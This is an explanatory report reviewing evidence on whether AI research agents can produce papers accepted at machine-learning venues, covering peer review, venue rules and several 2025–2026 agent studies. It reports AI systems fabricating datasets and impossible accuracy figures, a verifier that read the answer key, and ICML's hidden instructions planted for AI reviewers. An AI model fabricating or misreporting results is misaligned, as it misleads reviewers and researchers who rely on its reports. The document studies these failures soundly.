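The argument is weaker where reviewers have to take something on trust. They usually assume that the authors did what the manuscript describes. This mostly works with human authors, because fabricating a study can end a career and most researchers wouldn't do it anyway. An AI system has no career to lose, and it may describe an experiment incorrectly without anyone intending to deceive.

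Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory on a dataset to which they had added noise so that perfect accuracy was impossible. According to Undark, The AI Scientist-v2 still reported 95% accuracy and sometimes 100%. Both systems seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and written in the paper that they had used the original. A reviewer who only had the paper would have little chance of noticing, so Shah recommends that journals and conferences also inspect the code and research logs. Both systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do this less often, but readers couldn't tell from a paper's acceptance whether they do.

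Reviewers also miss problems that are visible in the manuscript. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The affected papers are a small share, about 1%, and a fake citation doesn't make the results wrong, but checking that a cited paper exists is much easier than checking an experiment.

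AI may also write some of the reviews. One AI conference in 2025 found that 21% of its reviews were probably AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. If language models write both a paper and some of its reviews, acceptance is weaker evidence of what human experts think of it.

Reviewers also normally assume that authors understand their own paper. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes how Shah, who is also an editor-in-chief of Transactions on Machine Learning Research, checked this in August 2026. He took ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to a conversation. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. The other seven conversations took place, and in three of them the authors could not answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the claimed results. The journal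 rejected all ten submissions. Shah chose from submissions that already looked bad, and authors can fail to understand a paper for reasons other than AI. Still, the test is quick and would catch some manuscripts that nobody has really read.

Blind review is therefore a reasonable way to compare how manuscripts look to reviewers, but it doesn't reliably show whether a system did the research it describes. That question matters more for AI-written papers than for most human-written ones.

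### What the venues allow

Most venues don't let an AI system be an author. Bianchi and colleagues say they started Agents4Science in 2025 partly because journals and conferences prohibited AI co-authors and researchers often hid how they used AI. arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post papers before review, told authors in January 2023 not to list a language model as an author. It holds the human authors responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it.

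Authors who use AI to help with a paper usually only have to disclose it. IEEE Access asks them to name the system in the acknowledgements, identify the parts it produced and explain how much they used it, as 林 reports. If the AI only improved the grammar, the journal recommends disclosure but doesn't require it.

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference has strict rules against purely AI-written papers and that authors must state clearly how they used AI. ICLR and NeurIPS both treat invented citations as grounds for rejection, according to The Decoder.

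ICML's best-known enforcement action was against using AI to write reviews. The conference requires authors to review other submissions and had banned them from using AI to do so. The organisers hid text in the papers they sent to reviewers, instructing any AI that read them to include certain phrases in the review. Semafor reports that this caught about 2% of authors and that ICML rejected hundreds of papers as a result.

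Some researchers would rather build separate venues. *aiXiv* (2025) proposes a platform where people and AI systems can submit and review papers. Its developers argue that traditional journals are often reluctant to take AI-generated research and that preprint servers don't check quality rigorously enough. A separate platform would solve the access problem, but acceptance there would carry less weight until researchers had reason to trust its reviews.

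Under these rules, a developer who wants to test a fully automated system at ICLR's main conference can't just submit the paper and disclose that an AI wrote it. The developer needs either special permission, as The AI Scientist's team had for the workshop, or enough human involvement to comply. The shortage of openly reported, fully AI-written papers at main conferences is therefore only weak evidence that systems can't produce them. The answers to forecasting questions about acceptance also depend partly on what the venues will allow.

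The rules are also hard to enforce. Sui admits that journals and conferences usually can't reliably detect AI-generated work, and Skuse only had to delete a notice and add his name. Some fully AI-written papers may already have been accepted at main conferences under human names. If so, nobody knows how many, or how many attempts it took.

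## What happens when an agent is given a researcher's own problem?

Two studies from 2026 come close to the situation in the forecast, but their results seem to contradict each other. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors firmly rejected the results. Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo improved on published methods for 86 of 107 problems. The results probably differ because people had already designed a test for ScientistTwo's problems, while the agents in the Kirgis study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

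### Two unpublished questions

Both questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

One question was about the personas of language models, which are stable patterns in how they behave. Training a model further on cheerful text, for example, changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether people could use such changes like coordinates, to measure a model's traits separately and combine them to control it. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test on a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

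The other question, about detecting shifts in tables of data, concerned TabPFN and similar models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a shift makes the predictions less accurate, without knowing the correct labels for the new rows. The alarm also had to ignore harmless changes, such as a change of units in a column, and exploit something specific to this kind of model.

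The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the computing budgets, and graded the finished papers as they would for a top conference. Each question covered only part of the original paper.

During the runs, people stepped in only for the bug fix, the extra day and the rewrites mentioned earlier, none of which concerned the research itself. The fix restarted the agent after each crash, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some accumulated context each time. Both agents got the extra day after handing in a list of what they would do next and drafts that their own reviewing helper rated "Weak Reject".

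### What the authors thought of the papers

David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, gave the agent's version 2 out of 6 ("Reject"). Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject") and said he was absolutely certain.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat general-purpose methods, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that nothing works. The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two existing detectors on artificially altered data, but its AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on data with real shifts. Nguyen also thought the method was either identical to one in an earlier paper or a fraction of another.

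Africa objected that the traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) looked hand-picked, and noted that the results didn't hold up when the agent expanded the list to ten. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so the method could appear to work even if the model had only picked up vocabulary. The paper also conceded that, in a fair comparison, changing the weights was no better than the existing approach of adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs.

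Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and the hundreds of hours of experiments they ran on graphics processors. Both also said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa found one result significant. Training a model on the style of misaligned answers made it sound like a misbehaving model but didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

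Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why such capable agents wrote such weak papers, and identified five recurring problems.

**Both agents showed poor judgement about what a good paper needs.** The TabPFN agent used real tables but added artificial shifts to them. It used data with naturally occurring shifts only at the end, to support conclusions it had already reached. Small or artificial datasets are fine for trying out an idea, but both agents also used them to reject ideas and draw general conclusions.

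**The agents responded uncreatively to criticism.** Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing helper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the authors made later. In the personas run, it called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case". The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and they gave serious objections about as much weight as minor ones. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

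The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours making its negative result more thorough instead of starting again. The experiment may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no option to report failure. The personas agent did try a different method during its extra day, but the nine-hour test failed, and by then it was too late to try much else.

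**The agents judged time and money poorly.** One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour.

**The agents forgot some of their instructions.** The team gave each agent one $60 review from refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available to the agents, but only one agent used it. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents had acknowledged their instructions early on, but over several days a scaffold has to keep compressing the record of an agent's work, and instructions can get lost.

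These problems overlap, and the coauthors disagree about what causes them. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to stick with an early conclusion. Better software could probably fix the last two problems on the list by repeating the instructions and preventing the agent from stopping early, but reminders seem less likely to teach an agent which experiment is convincing.

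### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this by repeating the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, on the same time and model budget. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop gave it a new review of its draft and restarted it.

This agent had the opposite budgeting problem: it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to another, and began testing one at a larger scale only when its credits were running low. That left a few hundred dollars for writing.

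The agent did find and use a dataset with a real shift, a significant improvement. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. This assessment is the team's own, and they report no grade from Nguyen for this run. Still, the run suggests that requiring an agent to use its whole budget doesn't ensure that it spends the money well.

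### What the researchers had expected

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a weak accept or better | One reject and one strong reject |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Both agents took them |
| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors the agent couldn't resolve | The agents resolved every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug |
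| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting or statistical fishing | The team found no significant misrepresentation |
| 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting errors | Both papers were too long |

The collaborators predicted the agents' research judgement about right but were too pessimistic about their engineering and honesty. They also gave a median 60% chance of a more moderate success, such as an answer that impressed the reviewer but wasn't an acceptable paper. Whether the agents managed this is debatable, since the authors liked some of the findings but not the answers.

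Two rejections don't show that 30% was too high. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, both would fail about half the time (0.7² = 49%). The reviews are more informative than the count, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance.

### ScientistTwo's 107 problems

ScientistTwo's record looks very different, so it matters where the problems came from. Nam and colleagues took 43 of them from the benchmark for AutoSOTA, an earlier system that tunes published methods to raise a single score. Those 43 are based on 38 NeurIPS 2025 papers and five ICLR 2026 papers. The other 64 came from ICML 2026 spotlight papers, which the conference had singled out for special attention. The team ran these through AutoSOTA's filter, which also checks that results are reproducible.

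The problems covered many subjects, including robotics, privacy, brain signals and game theory. But each came with a published method, working code, datasets and measures of success. None required the system to find a reasonable approach to an unanswered question.

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 33 of the 38 NeurIPS problems, four of the five from ICLR and 49 of the 64 from ICML. The average improvement among these successes was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains must have pulled up the average. Both figures combine different kinds of measure, and a 10% reduction in error isn't necessarily worth as much as a 10% increase in speed. To calculate the gains, the team had Gemini 3.6 Flash read the main results tables ten times and averaged its answers.

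The system could also build on its own work. On a problem about tokenisation (splitting text into pieces for a language model), it improved on the human method by 10.9%, then on its own method by 9.6%, and again by 8.2%.

Most of the checking was automated. An audit of the ICML papers reproduced the reported scores for all 49. When the developers removed the filter for rule-breaking code, the system produced a fiftieth "success", but the audit found that it broke the rules. The scores themselves therefore seem fairly trustworthy, at least for that group.

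The papers' quality as research is less clear. ScholarPeer, which guided the revisions, accepted 91.9% of the papers, and the outside reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted 72.1%. But the Stanford reviewer also recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that Africa and Nguyen later rejected, so its acceptance doesn't guarantee that an expert on the question would agree.

Nine human reviewers also read 33 of the papers, all from successful NeurIPS problems. On a scale where 3 means equal to the human-written paper and 5 strongly favours ScientistTwo, their overall average was 3.0. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of benchmarks and baselines (3.5) and slightly preferred the human methods (2.9). This is the best evidence that people would take the papers seriously. However, Nam and colleagues don't identify the reviewers or say whether they knew which papers were machine-written,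 and they don't report any grading by the researchers who wrote the original papers.

An original author might be harder to please, particularly about novelty. ScientistTwo retrieves only two papers through Google Search when it checks whether an idea is new. The TabPFN agent read far more, and Nguyen still thought its main method copied earlier work.

### Why a fixed test makes such a difference

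One of ScientistTwo's problems was fairly similar to the TabPFN question. It concerned X-Mahalanobis, a method for detecting images unlike those an image-recognition network was trained to handle. The method combines information from several layers of the network and gives more weight to layers whose values vary more. ScientistTwo pointed out that a layer might vary a lot because of irrelevant background detail, then designed a method that performed better.

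That was a sensible criticism and a real improvement. But X-Mahalanobis had already specified which images to use, which rival methods to compare and how to measure success. The TabPFN agent had to make the equivalent choices itself, and they drew some of Nguyen's strongest criticism.

A good benchmark also makes failure more informative. ScientistTwo tries its ideas on a small part of the benchmark and drops the ones that do badly. This resembles what went wrong in the shadow evaluations, but experts had chosen ScientistTwo's benchmark, so a bad result probably meant that the idea was weak. When the TabPFN agent's ideas failed on tests it had made up, the problem could have been the ideas or the tests. A researcher has to work out which it is before giving up on an idea, and the agents were poor at this.

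Earlier systems also struggled to choose their own tests. *The more you automate, the less you see* gave Agent Laboratory a list of datasets 1,000 times, and more than 80% of its choices were among the first four. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly between easy and hard datasets until it could see the best published scores, and then strongly favoured the easy ones. Both systems are old now, so these exact biases may be gone, but a fixed benchmark would have prevented them.

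A fixed test lets a system make progress through trial and error, but the system still needs good enough ideas to try. ResearchGym, a benchmark from early 2026, gives agents the data, baselines and test code from five recent papers but hides the papers' own methods. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, beat the human baselines in only one of 15 evaluations. ScientistTwo had newer models, more attempts and access to the best published method.

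ScientistTwo can also make some judgements about what counts as a contribution, at least when it has clean experimental results. On a problem about medical time series, one of its methods beat the baseline on five of six measures. Its critic agent still rejected the method because the gains came from standard training tricks rather than the new mechanism, and the system recorded the problem as a failure.

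How much this matters for the forecast depends on the kind of paper. Nam and colleagues argue that progress in AI is cumulative, with researchers finding the limits of the best current method and then surpassing it. Many machine-learning papers work this way. For those papers, ScientistTwo's results are more relevant than two very open questions about personas and TabPFN. The results are much less informative about problems that have no accepted test yet.

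### Could something else explain the gap?

The model is an unlikely explanation, since both projects used Opus 4.8 for the experiments. ScientistTwo also used Gemini 3.6 Flash, mostly for ideas and reviewing. More capable models could still do better on open-ended questions. In the team's trial runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, so capability clearly makes some difference. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but don't seem to have released results yet. Models have improved quickly since the summer, so the two rejections are weak evidence of what the latest ones can do.

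The scaffold probably explains part of the gap, since ScientistTwo tests two ideas per round for up to four rounds, while a general agent can settle on one early. In the survey, eight of the twelve collaborators said a stronger scaffold might fix a failed run, and three more said it would. But when the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the logs from the trial runs, its changes didn't address the main problems, and the agent in Codex failed in similar ways. A similar set-up with an older model had also built and released an iPhone app, so OpenClaw could at least support a long engineering project. The obvious experiment is to have a pipeline like ScientistTwo's attempt an open question, perhaps after a separate agent designs the benchmark.

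The graders were not neutral. Any shadow evaluation has biases, and Africa and Nguyen are also coauthors of the study. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway way. These biases could have lowered the papers' scores by a point or so, but they don't explain why the agents' own reviewers found many of the same flaws, or why both papers exceeded the page limit. The team has published the reviews, and the materials from one of the runs, so others can check.

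Two questions and five runs, including the trial runs and the repeat, are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that could answer half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference from ScientistTwo, because agents with its 80% success rate would fail both only about 4% of the time.

Finally, ScientistTwo worked on published papers, so its models might have seen useful material in training or online. The system is given the published method and has to beat it, so the risk is that it finds someone else's follow-up work and presents it as new. If this were the main reason for its success, it should do much worse on more recent papers. It succeeded on 87% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers and 77% of the ICML 2026 ones, a small enough gap that it could easily be due to chance or a difference in difficulty. Existing follow-up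 work may have helped a little, but it probably doesn't account for most of the 86 successes.

### Similar tests in the natural sciences

*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed et al., 2026) applied a similar method to the natural sciences. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised agent systems wrote full research papers, and experts in the field compared each one with an original study. The experts had not written the original studies, so attachment to their own approach could not bias the comparison. However, the studies were already public, so a system could have seen the answer.

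Gulluoglu and colleagues, from the same research group, appear to summarise this study's results. None of the five systems matched the scope or depth of the original papers. Results varied between runs of the same system, and the experts found severe hallucinations, major gaps in their coverage of the literature and overconfident conclusions. These failures are more striking if the systems had some chance of finding the original papers online.

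Gulluoglu and colleagues also gave three problems of their own to autonomous systems, then worked on the same problems themselves with AI assistance. One problem was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos, an autonomous research system, worked for about eight hours and wrote a convincing report that claimed several major discoveries. But it missed two important datasets. It also treated two nearly identical datasets as independent, which made its test of the predictions invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 listed reasonable datasets but never downloaded them.

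The researchers then assembled the data themselves and built models that scored 0.61 to 0.63 (on the same scale as AUROC above) for groups of patients the models hadn't seen. Given the same data, Kosmos scored 0.51 and Opus 4.8 about 0.45, no better than guessing. So supplying the data wasn't enough here, although the researchers' result was modest too.

The other two problems fit the explanation about fixed tests better. When the researchers asked AI systems to compare tools that read chemical structures from scientific papers, the systems never tested the tools on realistic papers, and the researchers had to build a test set. The last problem was to predict properties of possible drugs, such as solubility, from small datasets. It came with the data and a definite target to predict, and it was the only one of the three on which an autonomous system matched the human expert. These were mostly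 single runs from a short prompt, so they are weaker evidence of what agents can do with several days and a proper budget.

A larger test, the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), followed in October. In it, agents write follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions first for research integrity, then for completeness, and finally for whether they met the standard a scientist in the field would expect. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity step, and none passed all three.

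Like ScientistTwo, these agents started from a published paper, so a good starting point can't be the whole explanation for ScientistTwo's success. But these agents had to choose their own direction, and they weren't graded on beating the original method's score. The grading was also very strict. A submission failed a step if it missed any one criterion, such as having every reported number trace back to a recorded result or having code that matched the described method. Many human papers might fail too, so the zero is less damning than it sounds. The 114 integrity failures are more worrying for a researcher who wants to hand over a problem, because she would have to work out which parts of the paper to trust.

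## Can AI systems find research ideas worth pursuing?

A system given a research question has to come up with an idea for answering it, and a system given only a broad topic has to find the question too. Language models can produce thousands of such ideas for very little money. It is harder to tell which ones are worth several days of computing or a few months of a researcher's time.

### Novelty, feasibility and significance

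An idea is novel if nobody has tried it. Reviewers usually judge this from memory and a quick search. Software can search databases of papers, as The AI Scientist does, or turn ideas and papers into embeddings and measure how far apart they are. Any of these methods can miss an earlier paper that describes the same idea in different words.

An idea is feasible if someone could carry it out with the data, equipment and time available. Reviewers can estimate feasibility from a proposal, but they can't be sure until someone tries the idea.

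Significance is how much the answer would matter to other people. It is the hardest of these qualities to rate, because no search or experiment can settle it. Reviewers score it under names such as "excitement" or "impact". Citations give some evidence, but they take years to build up and partly reflect fashion.

A high score for one quality is weak evidence of a high score for the others. Sometimes nobody has tried an idea because it is impractical or because the answer wouldn't interest anyone. The LSTM study was easy to carry out and apparently new, but its reviewers questioned how far its results applied.

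In the forecast, a researcher supplies the problem and has presumably already decided it is worth solving. Much of the paper's significance comes from that choice, though a system can still answer an important question in a trivial way.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

In 2024, AI ideas seemed to beat those of experts. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language. The researchers wrote ideas of their own and reviewed a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. In all, 79 experts wrote nearly 300 reviews, according to a summary of *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*

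The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*), so the results are for a model that is now very old. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament that paired ideas with similar records.

The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05), and as slightly less feasible. Si and his coauthors warned that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and planned a second study in which people would carry out the ideas.

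In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea from either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the idea and wrote a four-page paper about the experiments. NLP experts then reviewed the papers blind.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists how far the average scores moved between the proposal and the finished project:

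| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on effectiveness, which is roughly how well the proposed method works, with 6.00 against 4.83 when both were proposals. Once the projects were finished, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That final difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that the human ideas were better, but much stronger evidence that the AI ideas lost their initial lead.

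The fall in novelty scores is a bit odd, since testing an idea doesn't make it less original. Presumably the reviewers could judge originality better from a complete paper. They could also see the results, whereas reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether a method will work, and a fluent proposal may make them optimistic. Si and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the researchers had lowered the scores by changing the ideas along the way.

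The way the agent selected ideas may also have contributed. It started with thousands of ideas per topic and kept those that looked best on paper. If looking good on paper is only loosely related to working, this filter will mostly select for how ideas look rather than whether they work. The human experts had tried to carry out ideas before, so they probably had a rough sense of what they could get to work.

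A proposal's ratings are therefore a poor guide to which AI ideas to pursue. This is a problem for systems like The AI Scientist, whose template-based version scores its own proposals before running any experiments. ScientistTwo handles this better by testing its ideas early. *Scientist World* (2026) applies the same principle to evaluating research systems, scoring each one by how much its method improves on the human researchers' method. This is a good way to find out whether an idea works, but not whether the problem was worth working on, because somebody has to choose the problem and the measure first.

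As of September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no later results for either Stanford test. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so their ideas may now hold up better when people carry them out, but nobody seems to have tested this as carefully.

### 936 studies by agents

The largest test of what AI agents choose to study ended in November 2026. Over twelve weeks, agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and shared them on a server run by alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the preprint reporting the experiment, *A Society of AI Scientists*.

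People chose the broad research themes, models, hardware and budgets. Times Higher Education reports that the agents chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses, and that each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication. People were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit the papers. However, Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories reported their own level of involvement, which nobody fully verified.

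All the research in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) was computational. Most experiments involved training or examining language models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

The agents reported failure unusually often. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis, and in the first laboratory to join, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This is an advantage over human researchers, who tend not to publish negative results, although the low rate of support could also mean that many of the hypotheses were poor.

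### How the studies compared with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months and removed the authors' names. Two Gemini models then scored the papers from 1 to 10. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports that the agents' papers averaged 9.02 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, and 9.32 against 7.23 for how well the claims matched the evidence. The human papers scored higher on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04).

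According to Maier, the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human preprints overall. The headline finding that agents are more rigorous than people may therefore reflect one laboratory's procedures more than the rigor of agents in general.

The gaps in novelty and significance are small, and they are hard to interpret because AI models gave the scores. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. If the Gemini judges did the same, they may have missed some of the difference. The scores also call for caution because, in another test in the experiment, all 21 text-only AI judges the team tried failed a simple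 check using text with scrambled words.

A second comparison, in continual learning, found a much larger gap. Continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The team compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. About 89% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier adds that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

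This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Leading conferences reject most submissions, and reviewers like new methods, so the human papers had already been selected partly for novelty. Human authors also have good career reasons to present a small change as a new method, while the agents got as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, the share of all submissions with something new would be as low as about 22% only if none of the rejected papers had anything new, which is hard to believe.

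### When someone ran the code

The Gemini judges read only the text, so their high scores for rigour also need a caveat. In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and referees. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' code and data. Maier reports that 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

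The figures count criticisms of things the referees already found suspicious, so they don't mean that half of the 936 studies were wrong. They do show that a paper can read well while its main conclusion depends on an error that a short script can expose.

Other agents had recomputed headline numbers from saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. Both findings can be true, because a reported number can match the output of a badly designed experiment. In one submission, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, so running it again would give the same excellent score. After a warning from the journal's editor, another agent found leaked answers in its own benchmark and withdrew its paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

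Errors like these also affect which ideas a system pursues next. Agents once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A bug like this can look like an important new discovery. The opposite mistake was more common. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A system that interprets its failed experiments this way will abandon some good ideas, much as the TabPFN agent did.

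### Letting the agent choose the question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran a smaller experiment that looked more closely at how an agent chooses a question. People described the research area in only a sentence or two, then published whatever the agent produced.

The agent was GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. It first wrote down the first three questions it thought of, and its instructions capped their score for non-obviousness at 2 out of 5. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, looked for fields outside computer science where each one might remove an obstacle, and wrote at least twelve more questions. It discarded a question if, for example, the answer followed from the definitions, the question didn't need the new technology, or no public data could check the result. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the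 best five. Finally, the agent added up its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose a question.

Fujimura reports five consecutive runs in which the agent received no research advice. Each run produced a complete paper, after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work on the first draft. Reporting consecutive runs avoids the problem of developers showing only their best outputs. However, after seeing three results, Fujimura departed from the registered plan by counting an earlier pilot as one of the five runs and skipping the last planned run. The report discloses this change.

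One of the papers tested whether satellite data could help match wetlands that flood in similar ways. An AI reviewer with access to the code found that scrambled satellite data changed the results about as much as real data did. The agent then rewrote the paper's main conclusion to say that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data. Because the agent could not measure water in the field, the study measured agreement with labels in a public wetland inventory. This made the question feasible to study but the answer less useful to wetland managers.

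Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave the five finished papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse's verdicts were often uncertain. Neither gave any of them a clear yes for a top conference. On a scale from 1 to 5, their averages were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design.

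No person had graded the papers, so these scores have the same weakness as those in the alphaXiv comparison. Still, the complaint about predictable answers is fairly specific. Fujimura similarly considers the system weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't already fixed by the design, though Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted Fujimura's report, from the project's records.

### Why are the ideas so familiar?

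Agents might propose familiar ideas because the models are limited, or because of their instructions, their budgets and the way their ideas are selected. The cause matters because a developer can rewrite instructions in an afternoon.

Instructions have a large effect on the subjects that agents choose. Fujimura made 13 development runs before the evaluation, changing the instructions between them. When the instructions set the field to computer science, the agents mostly studied things like caches, document search and tools for other agents. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, topics that closely resembled the limits the instructions had set for the run. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence that suggested looking for societal problems in open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates were about societal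 problems. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because other parts of the instructions changed too, but the shift is large enough to take seriously.

Budgets and incentives probably matter as well. The alphaXiv agents worked mostly on small models, and a human researcher with the same hardware would also have proposed small studies. In controlled trials, showing the agents one another's scores made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring, and human researchers do this too.

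But asking for originality doesn't seem to be enough. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from five language models, each used with five scaffolds or prompting methods. Every set-up included an explicit request for novel ideas. Each attempt started from five related papers, and most set-ups let the model search for more.

Tang and Yang turned each idea into an embedding and measured the cosine distance between pairs, which is larger when ideas are less similar. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between AI ideas and 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers that cited at least one of those papers were (0.410). Four of the models were fairly small, but the ideas from the strongest one, GPT-5.4, were the most tightly clustered and the closest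 to the starting papers.

The scaffold made some difference to how far the models' ideas were from the starting papers. The distance was 0.265 with no scaffold and 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, which prompted the model to propose something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The second figure is not far from the human one. But of the five set-ups, Agent Laboratory produced the ideas most similar to one another, and they covered a smaller share of the following year's popular topics than human papers did. The instruction seems to have moved the ideas away from the existing papers, but mostly in the same few directions.

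These measurements are limited because language models tend to write alike, and embeddings may pick up similar wording as well as similar ideas. The human papers also came from many people with different training and interests, and included only ideas that people had managed to carry out. One person asked to propose hundreds of ideas from the same five papers might also repeat herself.

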